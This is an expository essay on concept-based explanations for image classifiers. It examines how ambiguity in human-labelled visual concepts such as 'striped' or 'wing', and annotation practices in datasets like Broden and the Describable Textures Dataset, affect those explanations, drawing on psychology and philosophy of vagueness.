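# The ambiguity of human-defined visual concepts and its consequences for concept-based explanations

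## What concept-based explanations are and where human labels enter

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of concepts, which are properties or kinds of thing that people have names for, such as "striped", "wing", "bed" or "has a curved beak". If a model classifies a photograph as a zebra, the explanation might be that this output depends heavily on "striped" and hardly at all on "grassy". Nothing inside the model has these names attached, so people have to supply them, in most methods by labelling images.

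The models being explained are mostly image classifiers, programs that take in an image's pixel values, score each class on a fixed list, and predict the class with the highest score. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, using weights set during training, and passes on the results, called the layer's activations for that image. One position in a layer is a neuron, or unit. In networks built for images, a unit often produces a small grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the classes of a large collection of photographs. It does not specify which properties the network should learn to detect, and a person cannot tell what they are by reading a list of several thousand activations.

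### From highlighted pixels to words

Early explanation methods pointed to parts of the input. A saliency map, for example, marks each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter the class score, and displays the result as a heat map over the photograph. But one patch of an image has many properties at once. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a red sports car that a model has marked "positive". A saliency map highlights the car, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty, or what the model would do with a red bus.

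Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people can learn from saliency maps when the right answer is known. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption matched the object. A network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions gave a fair indication of which it used. They then showed 50 online workers saliency maps from two of the networks and asked how important the object and the caption had been. Workers answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

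This experiment is clearer evidence against saliency maps than for words. The workers saw only the maps, while Kim and colleagues themselves compared their concept-based scores with the known answer and found a close match. (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write that people who received the concept scores almost always answered correctly, but the original account of the experiment describes no such trial.) The motive for the change is still understandable, because people reason by grouping similar things together, as Yeh and colleagues argue, and a weight on a pixel is too low-level for that.

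### Three uses of labelled concepts

One use of human labels is to name a neuron, or unit, in a network. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images in which human annotators had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, and a program had added the colours. Broden is a probe dataset, a set of concept-labelled images that researchers run through a trained model to explain it. Suppose that one unit in a zebra-recognising network is most active on zebra flanks, awnings and barcodes. The method compares the places where the unit is strongly active with the places labelled "striped", repeats this for every other concept in the collection, and names the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap, provided that the overlap is large enough.

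Another use is to test how sensitive a finished model is to a concept, regardless of which neurons are involved. In Kim and colleagues' zebra example, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the space of activations that leads from the random photographs towards the striped ones, called the concept activation vector (CAV). The analyst nudges the activations of many zebra photographs a little way along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of these photographs whose "zebra" score goes up. The model needs no retraining, and the set of examples can be small. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

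Concept labels can also go into the model from the start. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. For the zebra, it might compute scores for "striped", "hoofed" and "has a mane", and then use only those scores to predict the class. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built models of this type for grading arthritis in knee x-rays and for identifying bird species. CBMs are attractive because a person can correct their concept scores, which is called an intervention. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that score and see how the grade changes.

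All three methods need images with concept labels, which are recorded judgments that a concept is present or absent in an image or a region of it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of the field, lists this need as a limitation of each method, mainly because suitable labels are hard to find. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes models that form their own concepts during training, without concept labels. These concepts have no names, so human judgment about words still enters later, when the people using the model work out what each concept stands for.

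### One word, three interpretations

The word "striped" has been interpreted three times by the time it appears in an explanation. An annotator must decide, yes or no, whether a tabby cat, a tartan shirt or a ploughed field is striped. She follows some rule, perhaps without being able to state it, but the dataset records only her answer.

The model receives only the images and their yes-or-no labels. Fitting a CAV or a bottleneck model means finding a numerical pattern that separates the images labelled "yes" from those labelled "no", and many patterns may do this equally well. If most of the striped examples were shirts, a pattern that responds to cloth might also separate the two groups. A reader of the explanation then sees the concept word beside a number and understands the word as she normally would. She has usually not seen the labelled images and may not know that there were any.

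A person and an automated method can describe the same unit in a neural network differently. For one unit in a network trained to recognise places, Bau and colleagues report that their method produced the name "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both names fit many of the same image patches, but only "horizontal lines" would lead a reader to expect the unit to react to a window blind. People also disagree about names written by other people. When Bau and colleagues asked a second group of raters whether the human-written names described what the units responded to, the raters accepted between 76% and 91% of them, depending on the layer, even though earlier raters had already approved all of these names.

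Researchers check whether people understand an explanation less often than one might expect. Evaluations commonly test whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour, catch its mistakes or trust it to the right degree. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that none of these tests directly establishes whether people understood the explanation, and cites several studies in which people interpreted explanations differently from how they were intended. Familiar words may make this problem worse. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a neuron in a language model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. They argue that the ordinary word encourages people to assume that the neuron matches human sentiment in every other respect, and they would prefer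 a new word as a reminder that it probably does not. Their position paper assumes that humans and machines form different concepts, but the warning about familiar words holds even if we assume only that nobody has checked whether the concepts match.

Marconato and colleagues define when a quantity inside a model has the same meaning as a person's concept. Suppose the person can vary each of her concepts separately and watch how the quantity changes. The quantity matches a concept if it meets two conditions. First, it must not change when she varies only other concepts, so a "striped" quantity stays the same when only the colour or the background changes. Second, it must, on average, move in one direction as she increases the matching concept, so adding stripes does not raise the score in one range and lower it in another. The second condition matters because a quantity could depend on stripes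 alone and still scramble their order so badly that no one could recognise them in it.

The definition describes the model much more precisely than the person. It takes the person's concept of "striped" as given, with a fixed range of values and a fixed meaning. It also assumes a single human observer, although the annotator and the reader are usually different people. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that concept labels tend to come from existing collections and may use a name in a sense incompatible with a particular user's. An explanation in words is therefore only as good as the match between the annotator's, the model's and the reader's meanings. It remains an open question when these meanings coincide and how differences between them affect the explanation.

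### Ambiguity, annotation error and model error

When a model's concept score conflicts with a reader's judgment, the meaning of the word is not always the cause. Suppose that a model gives a photograph a low score for "striped" and a reader objects. The concept may be ambiguous, which means that the word has borderline cases, several senses, or a use that shifts with context. For example, the photograph may show a blotchy tabby, and careful people who can see it clearly would disagree about whether it is striped. There may instead be annotation errors, such as plainly striped animals accidentally marked "not striped" in the photographs used to produce the score. Or the word may have been clear enough and the labels right, but the model learned to respond to something else.

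One way to tell the first two apart is by the annotator's reason for choosing the label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on language data, counts a label as an error if it was assigned for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, and distinguishes this from variation that reflects real ambiguity or subjectivity. It reports that in two datasets of human preferences, more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The proportions may well differ for visual concepts. An error is often obvious even without agreement on the right answer. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that "strawberry" is the wrong label for a photograph of a tree even if nobody knows the tree's species.

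Ambiguous words, annotator mistakes and missing visual information can all cause labels to differ within the same image dataset. Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, had 104 volunteers outline the objects in photographs of a water tank at different levels of cloudiness. Even in clear water, people differed over whether the hole in a mug's handle belongs to the mug and whether things that touch are one object or two. Of the 79 people who worked on clear images, 12 outlined the LEGO baseboard on which the scene stood. This is a mistake according to the reference labels, but the researchers call it arguably reasonable, and nothing in the word "object" clearly rules it out. One person outlined only the largest rock and left out other plainly visible things, which looks more like a failure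 to do the task. As the water grew cloudier, people missed more objects because the images no longer contained the information needed to identify them.

A disagreement rate would combine all of this into one number. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, only three of whom had worked with images. They separate error and ambiguity from three other problems: tasks that are impossible to do from the data, subjectivity, and the identity of the annotator. They also stress that annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way, so agreement is no safer a guide than disagreement. Sorting the cases automatically afterwards is also difficult. *VariErr NLI* (2024) separates errors from plausible variation by having annotators explain their labels and then validate them, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.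 Existing automatic error detectors did substantially worse on the resulting data than people did.

Plain annotation error is common enough to matter for explanations. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists some concepts in Broden, the collection used to name neurons, as having unreliable labels, and shows images wrongly labelled with a concept. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Park, Mun and colleagues found that even moderate corruption of the concept labels hurts a bottleneck model's predictions, the interpretability of its concepts and the effect of interventions. A small susceptible group of concepts accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Their comparison requires a clean set of labels, but the blotchy tabby has no clean label, and more careful annotators would still disagree about it.

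Researchers can detect model error by changing the image while keeping the concept word the same. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which bottleneck models still returned values for a concept after the part of the image containing it was masked. If a model does this for a hidden beak, it has probably learned to infer the beak from the rest of the bird, since the definition of a beak is not in question. CAVs and similar tests on trained models carry a related risk, which Lee and colleagues raise for classifiers trained on a network's activations. The classifier may find a pattern that correlates with the concept but that the network never uses.

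Researchers usually check a bottleneck model by its concept accuracy, the rate at which its predicted concepts match the labels on images held back from training. Koh and colleagues treat high accuracy as a sign that the model's concepts match the true ones, but caution that a skewed test set can hide a model's reliance on accidental correlations. Moreover, the "true" concepts are the annotators' recorded answers, so a model that reproduces one group's habit of calling tabbies striped would score perfectly and still mislead a reader who does not share the habit.

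## Why visual categories have no sharp boundaries

An annotator who cannot decide whether a tabby is striped might look for a definition of "striped". According to the classical view, every concept has a definition in the form of a set of conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for belonging to a category. For example, a figure is a triangle if and only if it is closed, flat and has three straight sides. Smith and Medin (1981) describe the underlying idea as a person keeping one summary that applies to every bird, rather than separate descriptions of robins, chickens and her own canary. If that summary is a definition, membership is never ambiguous. According to Koriat and Sorka (2017), the classical view remained dominant until the 1970s.

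"Striped" does not seem to have a precise definition. "Marked with parallel bands of contrasting colour" is a reasonable attempt, but it doesn't specify how many bands there must be, how parallel they must be or how strongly they must contrast. Someone could add exact numbers, but people who already use "striped" competently don't follow any.

### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many are contests with a winner and a loser, but solitaire has only one player, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. He suggested that games are connected by overlapping similarities, much as relatives may share a nose, a walk or a temper without any one trait being common to the whole family. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, write the pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each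 item shares a feature with the next but AB and DE share none.

Rosch and Mervis concede that a philosopher can always invent some condition that covers every game, so they studied the attributes that people actually associate with things. They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, which for furniture ranged from chairs to telephones. Four hundred students had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes, and each item was given to 20 of them. Two judges then removed obvious falsehoods and filled in obvious gaps. In four categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two, none was. Even the shared attributes did not always distinguish a category from others, since people eat all fruit but also eat many other things.

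The researchers then gave each item a family resemblance score. Each attribute was worth one point for every item in the category that had it, so an attribute shared by 15 of the 20 vehicles was worth 15 points. An item's score was the sum of the points for its attributes. Other people had already rated each item's typicality, meaning how well it fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings matched closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 in the six categories. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and zero. Rosch and Mervis suggest this explains why definitions seem so plausible. People who hear "fruit" think of apples and oranges, which have a lot in common, and assume the same is true of olives.

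Pictures gave similar results. For 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the correlation between family resemblance and typicality ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Many more attributes were common to all chairs than to all furniture, so a word like "chair" comes closer to the classical ideal. The less typical chairs also had more in common with sofas, stools and cushions.

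These are only correlations, and familiarity could explain them instead. However, *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, points out that most people see rugs as often as tables, yet find tables much more typical of furniture. Rosch and Mervis also found that overlap is enough to produce typicality, at least for letter strings, in an experiment with invented categories where they could control the overlap directly. In one version, students made an average of 2.4 errors while learning the strings that shared the most letters with the rest of their category, and 9.5 errors for those that shared the fewest. After practice, they also recognised the high-overlap strings faster (532 milliseconds against 765) and ranked them as more typical.

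### Typicality and membership

None of this proves that categories lack sharp boundaries. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is still fully a bird. Rosch and Mervis deliberately chose pictures that people would clearly call cars or chairs, even the least typical ones. Their rating scale also mixed typicality with membership, since the worst rating meant that a picture either fitted the category very poorly or did not belong to it at all.

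A classical theorist can accept that people rate some members of a category as more typical than others and still insist that the category has a definition. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) makes this objection using odd numbers. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, with 3 ahead of 447. Yet every whole number is either odd or not, and participants who were asked directly agreed. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) discusses a similar case. A typical grandmother has white hair and bakes cookies, but any woman whose child has a child is a grandmother.

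The fact that some members of a category are more typical than others does not show that membership is a matter of degree. But this does not give us a definition of "striped" or "furniture", and experiments that ask about membership directly do find unclear cases. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, such as apple to fruit or bookends to furniture, and repeated the questions about a month later. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about bookends, and many changed their own answers. Overall, 17% of answers differed from the majority's. According to a summary quoted in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, students changed 22% of their answers for intermediate items and under 3% for the best examples and clear non-members.

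The students seem to have been uncertain about the borderline items specifically, since careless answering would have produced changes throughout the list. Each student's answers still matched their own earlier answers considerably better than they matched other students' answers, so some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people, which asking one annotator twice would not reveal. However, the students judged written words, and a photograph of a particular bookend may be easier or harder to classify than bookends in general.

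Hampton used the same data to check how typicality and membership are related. The chance that people accepted an item rose with its typicality along a fairly regular curve, as one would expect if people accept whatever is similar enough to their idea of the category. However, people systematically rated unfamiliar items as less typical than their membership would suggest, and things that merely looked like members as more typical. Typicality ratings therefore help locate borderline cases, but they cannot replace asking people whether the word applies.

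### Cups, bowls and changing contexts

The linguist William Labov (1973) studied the boundary between "cup" and "bowl" with line drawings of vessels that became wider relative to their depth. People called the narrow vessels cups and the widest ones bowls. The share who said "cup" fell gradually as the vessels widened, and there was no width at which everyone switched. Labov then asked people to imagine the same vessels with different contents, such as coffee or mashed potatoes. Imagining food made them say "bowl" for vessels they would otherwise have called cups. The course notes *Sémantique distributionnelle*, from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle, reproduce his graphs of both effects.

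Labov summed up his findings in a rule with two limits. Let r be the distance of the vessel's proportions from equal width and depth. Up to an inner limit, r_b, people always say "cup". Beyond an outer limit, r_t, they never do. Between the limits, the probability of "cup" is

(r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b),

which falls steadily from one to zero. A handle, a saucer or use for hot drinks raises the inner limit, so a vessel with these features can be wider and still be a cup. The rule is as exact as a definition, but what it gives in the middle range is a probability. It also depends on what the vessel is for, which a photograph of an empty vessel may not show.

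The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that context affects which features people attend to and which members of a category they consider typical. In experiments from 1982, people thought of a basketball as round in any setting, but thought of it as able to float only when the setting made that relevant. In later work, he asked the same Americans to judge the same birds from different points of view. They judged robins and eagles to be typical from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks to be typical from what they imagined to be a Chinese one. Koriat and Sorka (2015) count such effects, along with borderline cases and inconsistent answers, among the findings that led psychologists to replace the classical view.

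### What shape a category has

We can compare the theories that replaced it by imagining a map on which similar things lie close together. For "striped", one axis might represent how strongly the bands contrast and another how regular they are. A zebra would lie near one corner, a plain white horse would lie near the opposite corner, and tabby cats would be spread out between them.

In prototype theory, a category is centred on an idealised member, the prototype, which need not be a real thing because it combines the attributes that tend to go together in the category. Hampton breaks the theory into three parts: a description of the prototype, a measure of how similar something is to that description, and a threshold of similarity above which people say it belongs to the category. On the map, "striped" would be a round or oval patch around the ideal case. Two annotators may agree completely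 about the ideal and still disagree about whether a tabby is striped because one has a higher threshold.

The psychologist Lance Rips challenged this account by asking people to imagine an object halfway in size between the largest coin of a certain type and the smallest pizza. Across several such pairs, 69% of people found the object more similar to the category with a fixed size, such as the coin, but 63% thought it more likely to belong to the category whose size varies, such as the pizza. Hampton seems to answer this challenge well by saying that coins may have a stricter threshold than pizzas, and that people can learn how strict to be from the examples they encounter.

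Another of Rips's examples is harder to explain in this way. After hazardous chemicals turned a bird-like creature into an insect-like one, people judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. They seem to have considered the creature's origin as well as its appearance. Hampton points out that a prototype can include hidden attributes such as parentage, and in his own earlier study appearance often outweighed parentage. Only a third of participants said that the offspring of two zebras was really a zebra when, after a special diet, it looked and behaved exactly like a horse. People evidently give different weights to a thing's appearance and its history, and an annotator who has only a photograph must infer the history from the appearance.

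In exemplar theory, people remember individual cases and compare each new thing with all of them, so a category needs no centre. In Robert Nosofsky's version, the similarity between a remembered case and the new thing falls exponentially with the distance between them, and people favour the category whose cases have the largest total similarity. A category can therefore have almost any shape. For someone who remembers striped shirts and striped fish but little in between, "striped" would cover two separate regions of similarity space. The theory also predicts that people with different experience will draw the boundary in different places, even if they learned the same definition.

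In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed the stricter rule that a natural property occupies a convex region, which means that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are both red, every shade on the straight line between them is also red. One way to obtain such regions is to choose a prototype for each colour and assign every shade to the nearest prototype by straight-line distance. The resulting boundaries are sharp, so the theory needs something more to account for borderline shades. Igor Douven and colleagues (2013) suggested that each colour has many equally good prototypes. Each choice of prototypes puts the boundaries in slightly different places, and the borderline shades are those that change category from one choice to another.

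Concepts need not all have the same shape. Colours are good candidates for convex regions, because people can compare them along a few continuous dimensions. "Furniture" is a much weaker candidate, since it is unclear what would lie halfway between a lamp and a rug. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, outline a pluralistic view in which concepts have different types of structure. This view fits the experiments better than assuming one structure for all concepts.

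### Vagueness, polysemy and context dependence

The blotchy tabby is a borderline case caused by vagueness. The annotators understand "striped" in the same way, but its meaning does not determine whether the cat is striped. Polysemy occurs when a word has several related senses. A bird, an aeroplane and a hospital can each have a wing, and an annotator who marks the hospital's east wing has used an ordinary sense of the word, though perhaps not the one the researcher wanted. In context dependence, whether a word applies can change with the surroundings, the comparison or the purpose, even though the thing and the word's general meaning stay the same. For example, Labov's vessel is a cup when it holds coffee and a bowl when it holds potatoes.

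These problems need different remedies. For the wing, the researcher can replace one label with several, such as "bird wing" and "aircraft wing". Splitting the label would not help with the tabby, because "boldly striped" and "faintly striped" have an unclear boundary too. For the tabby, the researcher can use either an agreed cut-off, which people must then learn, or a label that records the doubt. A half-and-half label would be a mistake for the hospital wing, which is fully a wing in one sense and not at all in another. For the vessel, the question has to include the context, for example by asking whether this would be a cup if someone were drinking coffee from it.

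In practice the problems overlap. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, tried to separate people who set different cut-offs from people who apply different criteria. (They use "ambiguity" only for different criteria, which is narrower than the usual meaning.) Suppose everyone thinks a sport must be physically demanding. Some people will require more effort than others, but they will all rank activities in the same order, so anyone who accepts darts should also accept hiking. People who care more about rules and competition may rank darts above hiking, and so accept darts but reject hiking.

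The researchers asked 250 students about 24 possible members of each of eight categories. Their statistical model sorted the students into groups and gave each group its own ordering of the items. Models of this type usually take the form

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(b − t))),

where b is how well the item meets the group's criteria, t is how much the individual demands, and a is how steeply the probability rises as b passes t. When b equals t, the person is equally likely to say yes or no. Adding groups always lets the model fit more closely, so the researchers used a measure that penalises extra groups and kept them only if the improvement was large enough.

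One group was enough for fruit, vegetables and furniture, which suggests that students differed only in their cut-offs. Insects, fish, tools and sports needed two groups, and sciences needed three. The sports groups, with 51% and 49% of students, disagreed about darts and hiking in the way described. For fish, the larger group considered whales likelier members than oysters, and the smaller group thought the opposite. The groups still had much in common. Their orderings for sports, for example, had a correlation of 0.91, which explains how people can talk about sport without noticing that they use different criteria.

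This result means that averages can mislead someone collecting concept labels. If half the annotators call something a sport, they may all consider it close to the same cut-off, or they may form two confident groups with opposite views. A more precise cut-off could help in the first case but would not resolve the disagreement in the second. The same annotators' answers to other items can distinguish the two cases, which the percentage alone cannot do. The evidence comes from psychology students at one Belgian university who judged written nouns, so the proportions may be quite different for visual words and for a more varied group of people.

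### Can both annotators be right?

When annotators disagree about whether a hospital has a wing, both can be right because they are using different senses of "wing". Annotators who disagree about whether a tabby is striped mean the same thing by "striped", and whether both can be right depends on which theory of vagueness is correct.

Philosophers often approach vague boundaries through a series of small changes. For example, a cat's stripes might fade so gradually across a thousand photographs that no one can see a difference between neighbouring pictures. The cat is clearly striped in the first picture and clearly plain in the last. It seems absurd that a single invisible step could turn a striped cat into a plain one, but if no step does, the cat in the last picture must be striped too.

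Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), accepts that one of these steps does make the difference. In his view, "striped" has a sharp boundary. People's overall use of the word determines where it lies, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Exactly one of the two annotators is therefore right about the tabby. The other is wrong, but not through carelessness, because nobody could have known the answer. This account keeps ordinary logic intact, but its main difficulty is to explain how millions of people's loose use of a word could set the boundary at one particular picture out of a thousand.

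Kit Fine (1975) developed the alternative view that people's use of a word leaves several boundaries admissible. "This cat is striped" is true if it holds wherever one draws the line within the admissible range, false if it fails wherever one draws it, and neither for a borderline cat. Strictly speaking, then, neither annotator has said anything true or false, and neither has misused the word. One may go further and let speakers choose any admissible line for the purpose at hand. Both judgments are then permissible, although nobody can consistently adopt both at once. Oddly, Fine's approach makes it true that some picture is the last one with a striped cat, because this holds wherever one draws the line, even though no particular picture is definitely the last.

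On the degree account, a cat can be partly striped. In Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets (1965), each thing has a degree of membership between zero and one. If the tabby is striped to degree 0.6, "striped" is 0.6 true and "not striped" is 0.4 true, so both annotators are partly right and one is closer to the truth. This fits the impression that the stripes fade gradually. But in Zadeh's system a statement joined by "and" is only as true as its less true part, so "the cat is striped and not striped" is 0.4 true. Many people would call that sentence simply false, as it is on Fine's account. It is also hard to say why the correct degree would be 0.6 and not 0.61.

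McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment shows that people have no shared, stable boundary for words like "furniture". They concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, but their data are compatible with all three accounts, because people would also disagree if they were guessing at a hidden boundary or if each chose a different admissible one. For the same reason, the share of people who say "yes" is not necessarily a degree of membership, though some experimenters define it that way. If 60 of 100 annotators call the tabby striped, it may be striped to degree 0.6, or each annotator may have a sharp cut-off, and 60 of those cut-offs are low enough to include this cat. A soft label of 0.6, which records a degree instead of a yes or no, would describe the cat in the first case and the annotators in the second.

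## Why textures, materials, parts and objects are hard to define

Annotators would disagree about the blotchy tabby even if they saw it in person. A photograph adds to the difficulty because it shows a thing at only one distance, in one light and from one side. The kind of concept determines which of these limits matters most. The borders between textures, materials, parts, objects and colours are also unclear.

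### Texture and scale

"Striped", "dotted" and "cracked" are texture words. Researchers have analysed texture in images since the 1960s without agreeing on what it is. Haralick's survey from the late 1970s, *Statistical and Structural Approach to Texture*, found no precise definition and called most techniques for telling textures apart ad hoc. *Texture Analysis* (Tuceryan and Jain, 1998) quotes half a dozen definitions and concludes that researchers choose one to suit their application. *The pointwise multiscale texture operator* (Fernández García and Fernández Muñiz, 2026) reports that no definition is universally accepted yet. People can usually say that a texture repeats a small pattern, but it is unclear what counts as a pattern, how to measure repetition, and over what range of sizes to look for it.

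Definitions of texture conflict. *Design Characterization for Black-and-White Textures in Visualization* (2023) quotes a widely accepted one from 1970 by Hawkins, who required that some local order repeat over a region much larger than itself, that the parts be arranged non-randomly, and that they be roughly the same size throughout. A shirt with twenty even stripes fits this definition well, but a zebra fits it less well because its stripes are broad on the flank and narrow on the legs. Another definition in Tuceryan and Jain's list would exclude the shirt, because it restricts texture to areas with no parts that appear countable.

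Some definitions of texture are useful only for the task they were made for. According to Tuceryan and Jain, texture in radar images of land means how much the scene varies locally, which helps distinguish water from farmland. In ultrasound images of the heart, it means the amount of randomness, which is lower near the heart wall than in the blood.

Texture also depends on scale. From a few centimetres away, a brick is an object with a rough surface. From across a garden, hundreds of bricks form a texture, and from the far end of the street they blur together and the wall becomes a single object. UBC's *Lecture 10*, from a computer vision course, defines texture by scale, as detail too small to resolve into separate elements but large enough to affect the measurements across an image. Taken strictly, this definition excludes a brick wall whose bricks are easy to see. But Angelopoulou's lecture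 slides, *Texture*, give a brick wall as a standard example, and contrast a single stripe with the stripes on a zebra.

Fernández García and Fernández Muñiz propose a measure that takes scale into account. They blur an image by replacing each point z with a weighted average of its surroundings, where σ is the width of the blur. If U(z, σ) is the blurred value, their texture measure is

τ(z, σ) = ∂U(z, σ)/∂σ,

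the rate at which the value changes as the blur widens. For regular stripes whose brightness varies as cos(ωx), this gives

τ(z, σ) = −ω²σ exp(−ω²σ²/2) cos(ωz).

This response is strongest at σ = 1/ω, about one-sixth of the distance from one stripe to the next. Broad and narrow stripes therefore produce their strongest responses at different amounts of blur. The measure is exact, but it also responds to a single edge between a dark area and a light one, so a person must still decide how many edges make a texture.

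Scale affects whether a concept label matches the network's input. An annotator may correctly label a distant zebra "striped" because its stripes are obvious in a large photograph, while the network receives a reduced copy in which the zebra is grey and there are no stripes to detect.

### The Describable Textures Dataset

Most of the texture words in concept-based explanations come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which contains 5,640 images labelled with 47 English words. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Describing Textures in the Wild*. They started from 98 words identified in *The Texture Lexicon* (Bhushan, Rao and Lohse, 1997), a psychological study of how people group texture words. They dropped words for surface shape, such as "corrugated", and words such as "messy", which *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (Cimpoi,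 Maji and colleagues, 2015) later described as highly subjective. They also merged words they considered similar, such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed".

"Describing Textures in the Wild" keeps "striped", "banded" and "lined" as separate categories. One might call a thin mark a line, a broad one a band, and one in between a stripe, but no particular width separates them. Width in a photograph also depends on the camera's distance, so the lines on lined paper can look like bands in a close-up.

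The researchers searched Google and Flickr for the words and related terms, and downloaded about 100,000 images. Paid online workers removed poor images and any that were not almost entirely filled by a texture. For each word, the researchers then wrote instructions containing a dictionary definition and examples of images that did and did not match. Three workers voted on each candidate image. For each word, the researchers checked by hand about 200 of the images with the most votes and kept 120. This procedure favours clear cases. A blotchy tabby would probably have received too few votes, and someone who learned "striped" from the selected images would have little guidance on whether the word applies to that cat.

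At this stage each image had one "key" word, which was the word the researchers had selected it for. But several words can fit an image, and Cimpoi and colleagues give the example of marble that is veined, stratified and cracked at once. Asking five people about every other word for every image would have required more than a million answers. The researchers therefore asked about all the words for only 12 images per key word, and used the answers to estimate which words tend to occur together. For the remaining images they asked only about words likely to occur with the key word, around ten per image, and assumed that the rest did not apply. They later refined the choice of questions with a program that had learned to recognise the textures.

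They estimate that this recovered every applicable word for at least 75% of images and missed an average of one in four applicable words for another 20%. A recorded "no" may therefore mean that nobody was asked whether the word applied. This gap in the labelling would exist even if every word had a precise meaning.

The way the researchers combined the five answers introduces ambiguity. They used a statistical model that assumes each question has a true answer and estimates it together with each worker's bias and error rate. They accepted a word if its estimated probability was above 60%. Most probabilities were close to zero or 100%, which Cimpoi and colleagues took as a sign that little noise remained. But a model of this kind can produce such probabilities even when people disagree. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and each worker is right 90% of the time, independently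 of the others. If four say "yes" and one says "no", the odds in favour of "yes" are 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1, and the probability is about 99.9%. The model treats the fifth worker's answer as a mistake, though she may have had a good reason for it. Cimpoi and colleagues attribute disagreement partly to the subjectivity of the words and partly to distracted, adversarial or unqualified workers.

The dataset can be used with the key words alone or with all the recorded words, and the choice matters when words overlap. With key words alone, an image selected for "banded" counts as not striped, even if it looks striped. With all the words, it can count as both, but only if someone checked whether it was also striped.

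Programs trained on the dataset identified "chequered" textures almost perfectly but were much less accurate on "blotchy" and "smeared" ones. This could be because people apply "blotchy" less consistently or because blotches vary more in appearance than chequers, and the result does not show which. The programs also used some words oddly. When Cimpoi and colleagues applied them to photographs of leaves, "spiralled" was prominent for leaves whose veins radiate outwards, a pattern few people would call a spiral.

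A fixed list also limits what annotators can express. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (Wu, Timm and Maji, 2020) instead collected free descriptions, which can mention the colour of dots as well as their presence. The models tested captured some of these properties but often failed on combinations, including the colours of dots.

### Materials, things and stuff

Texture words describe a pattern, and material words describe what something is made of. *On Seeing Stuff* (Adelson, 2002), a talk abstract, distinguishes objects from the stuff that makes them up, and gives the example of a household robot that finds something white on a countertop. It could be a pile of sugar, a crumpled napkin or a dollop of cream cheese. The robot has to handle each differently, but their rough outlines may not be enough to tell them apart.

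Cimpoi and colleagues consider materials objective, in contrast to textures. This is reasonable for the cream cheese, which anyone could identify by tasting it. But annotators have only the photograph, and a plastic table with a printed wood grain may look exactly like a wooden one. They also have to decide whether "wood" means the substance or the appearance. The table counts as wood only if the word means the appearance, which may be the more useful meaning for explaining a network that receives only pixels. Under that meaning, a painted wooden door would not count, because the paint hides the wood.

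Pattern and material are only loosely related. Cimpoi and colleagues applied their 47 words to 1,000 photographs of ten materials and measured how much knowing whether a word applied reduced uncertainty about the material, and vice versa. They report average reductions of 14% for guessing the material from a word and 0.5% for the reverse, but these figures appear to be swapped. The shared information is the same in both directions, and a choice among ten equally common materials is much more uncertain than a yes or no, so the shared information must be a smaller fraction of the uncertainty about materials. Whichever way round the figures go, knowing that a surface is "veined" does not establish that it is marble, or vice versa.

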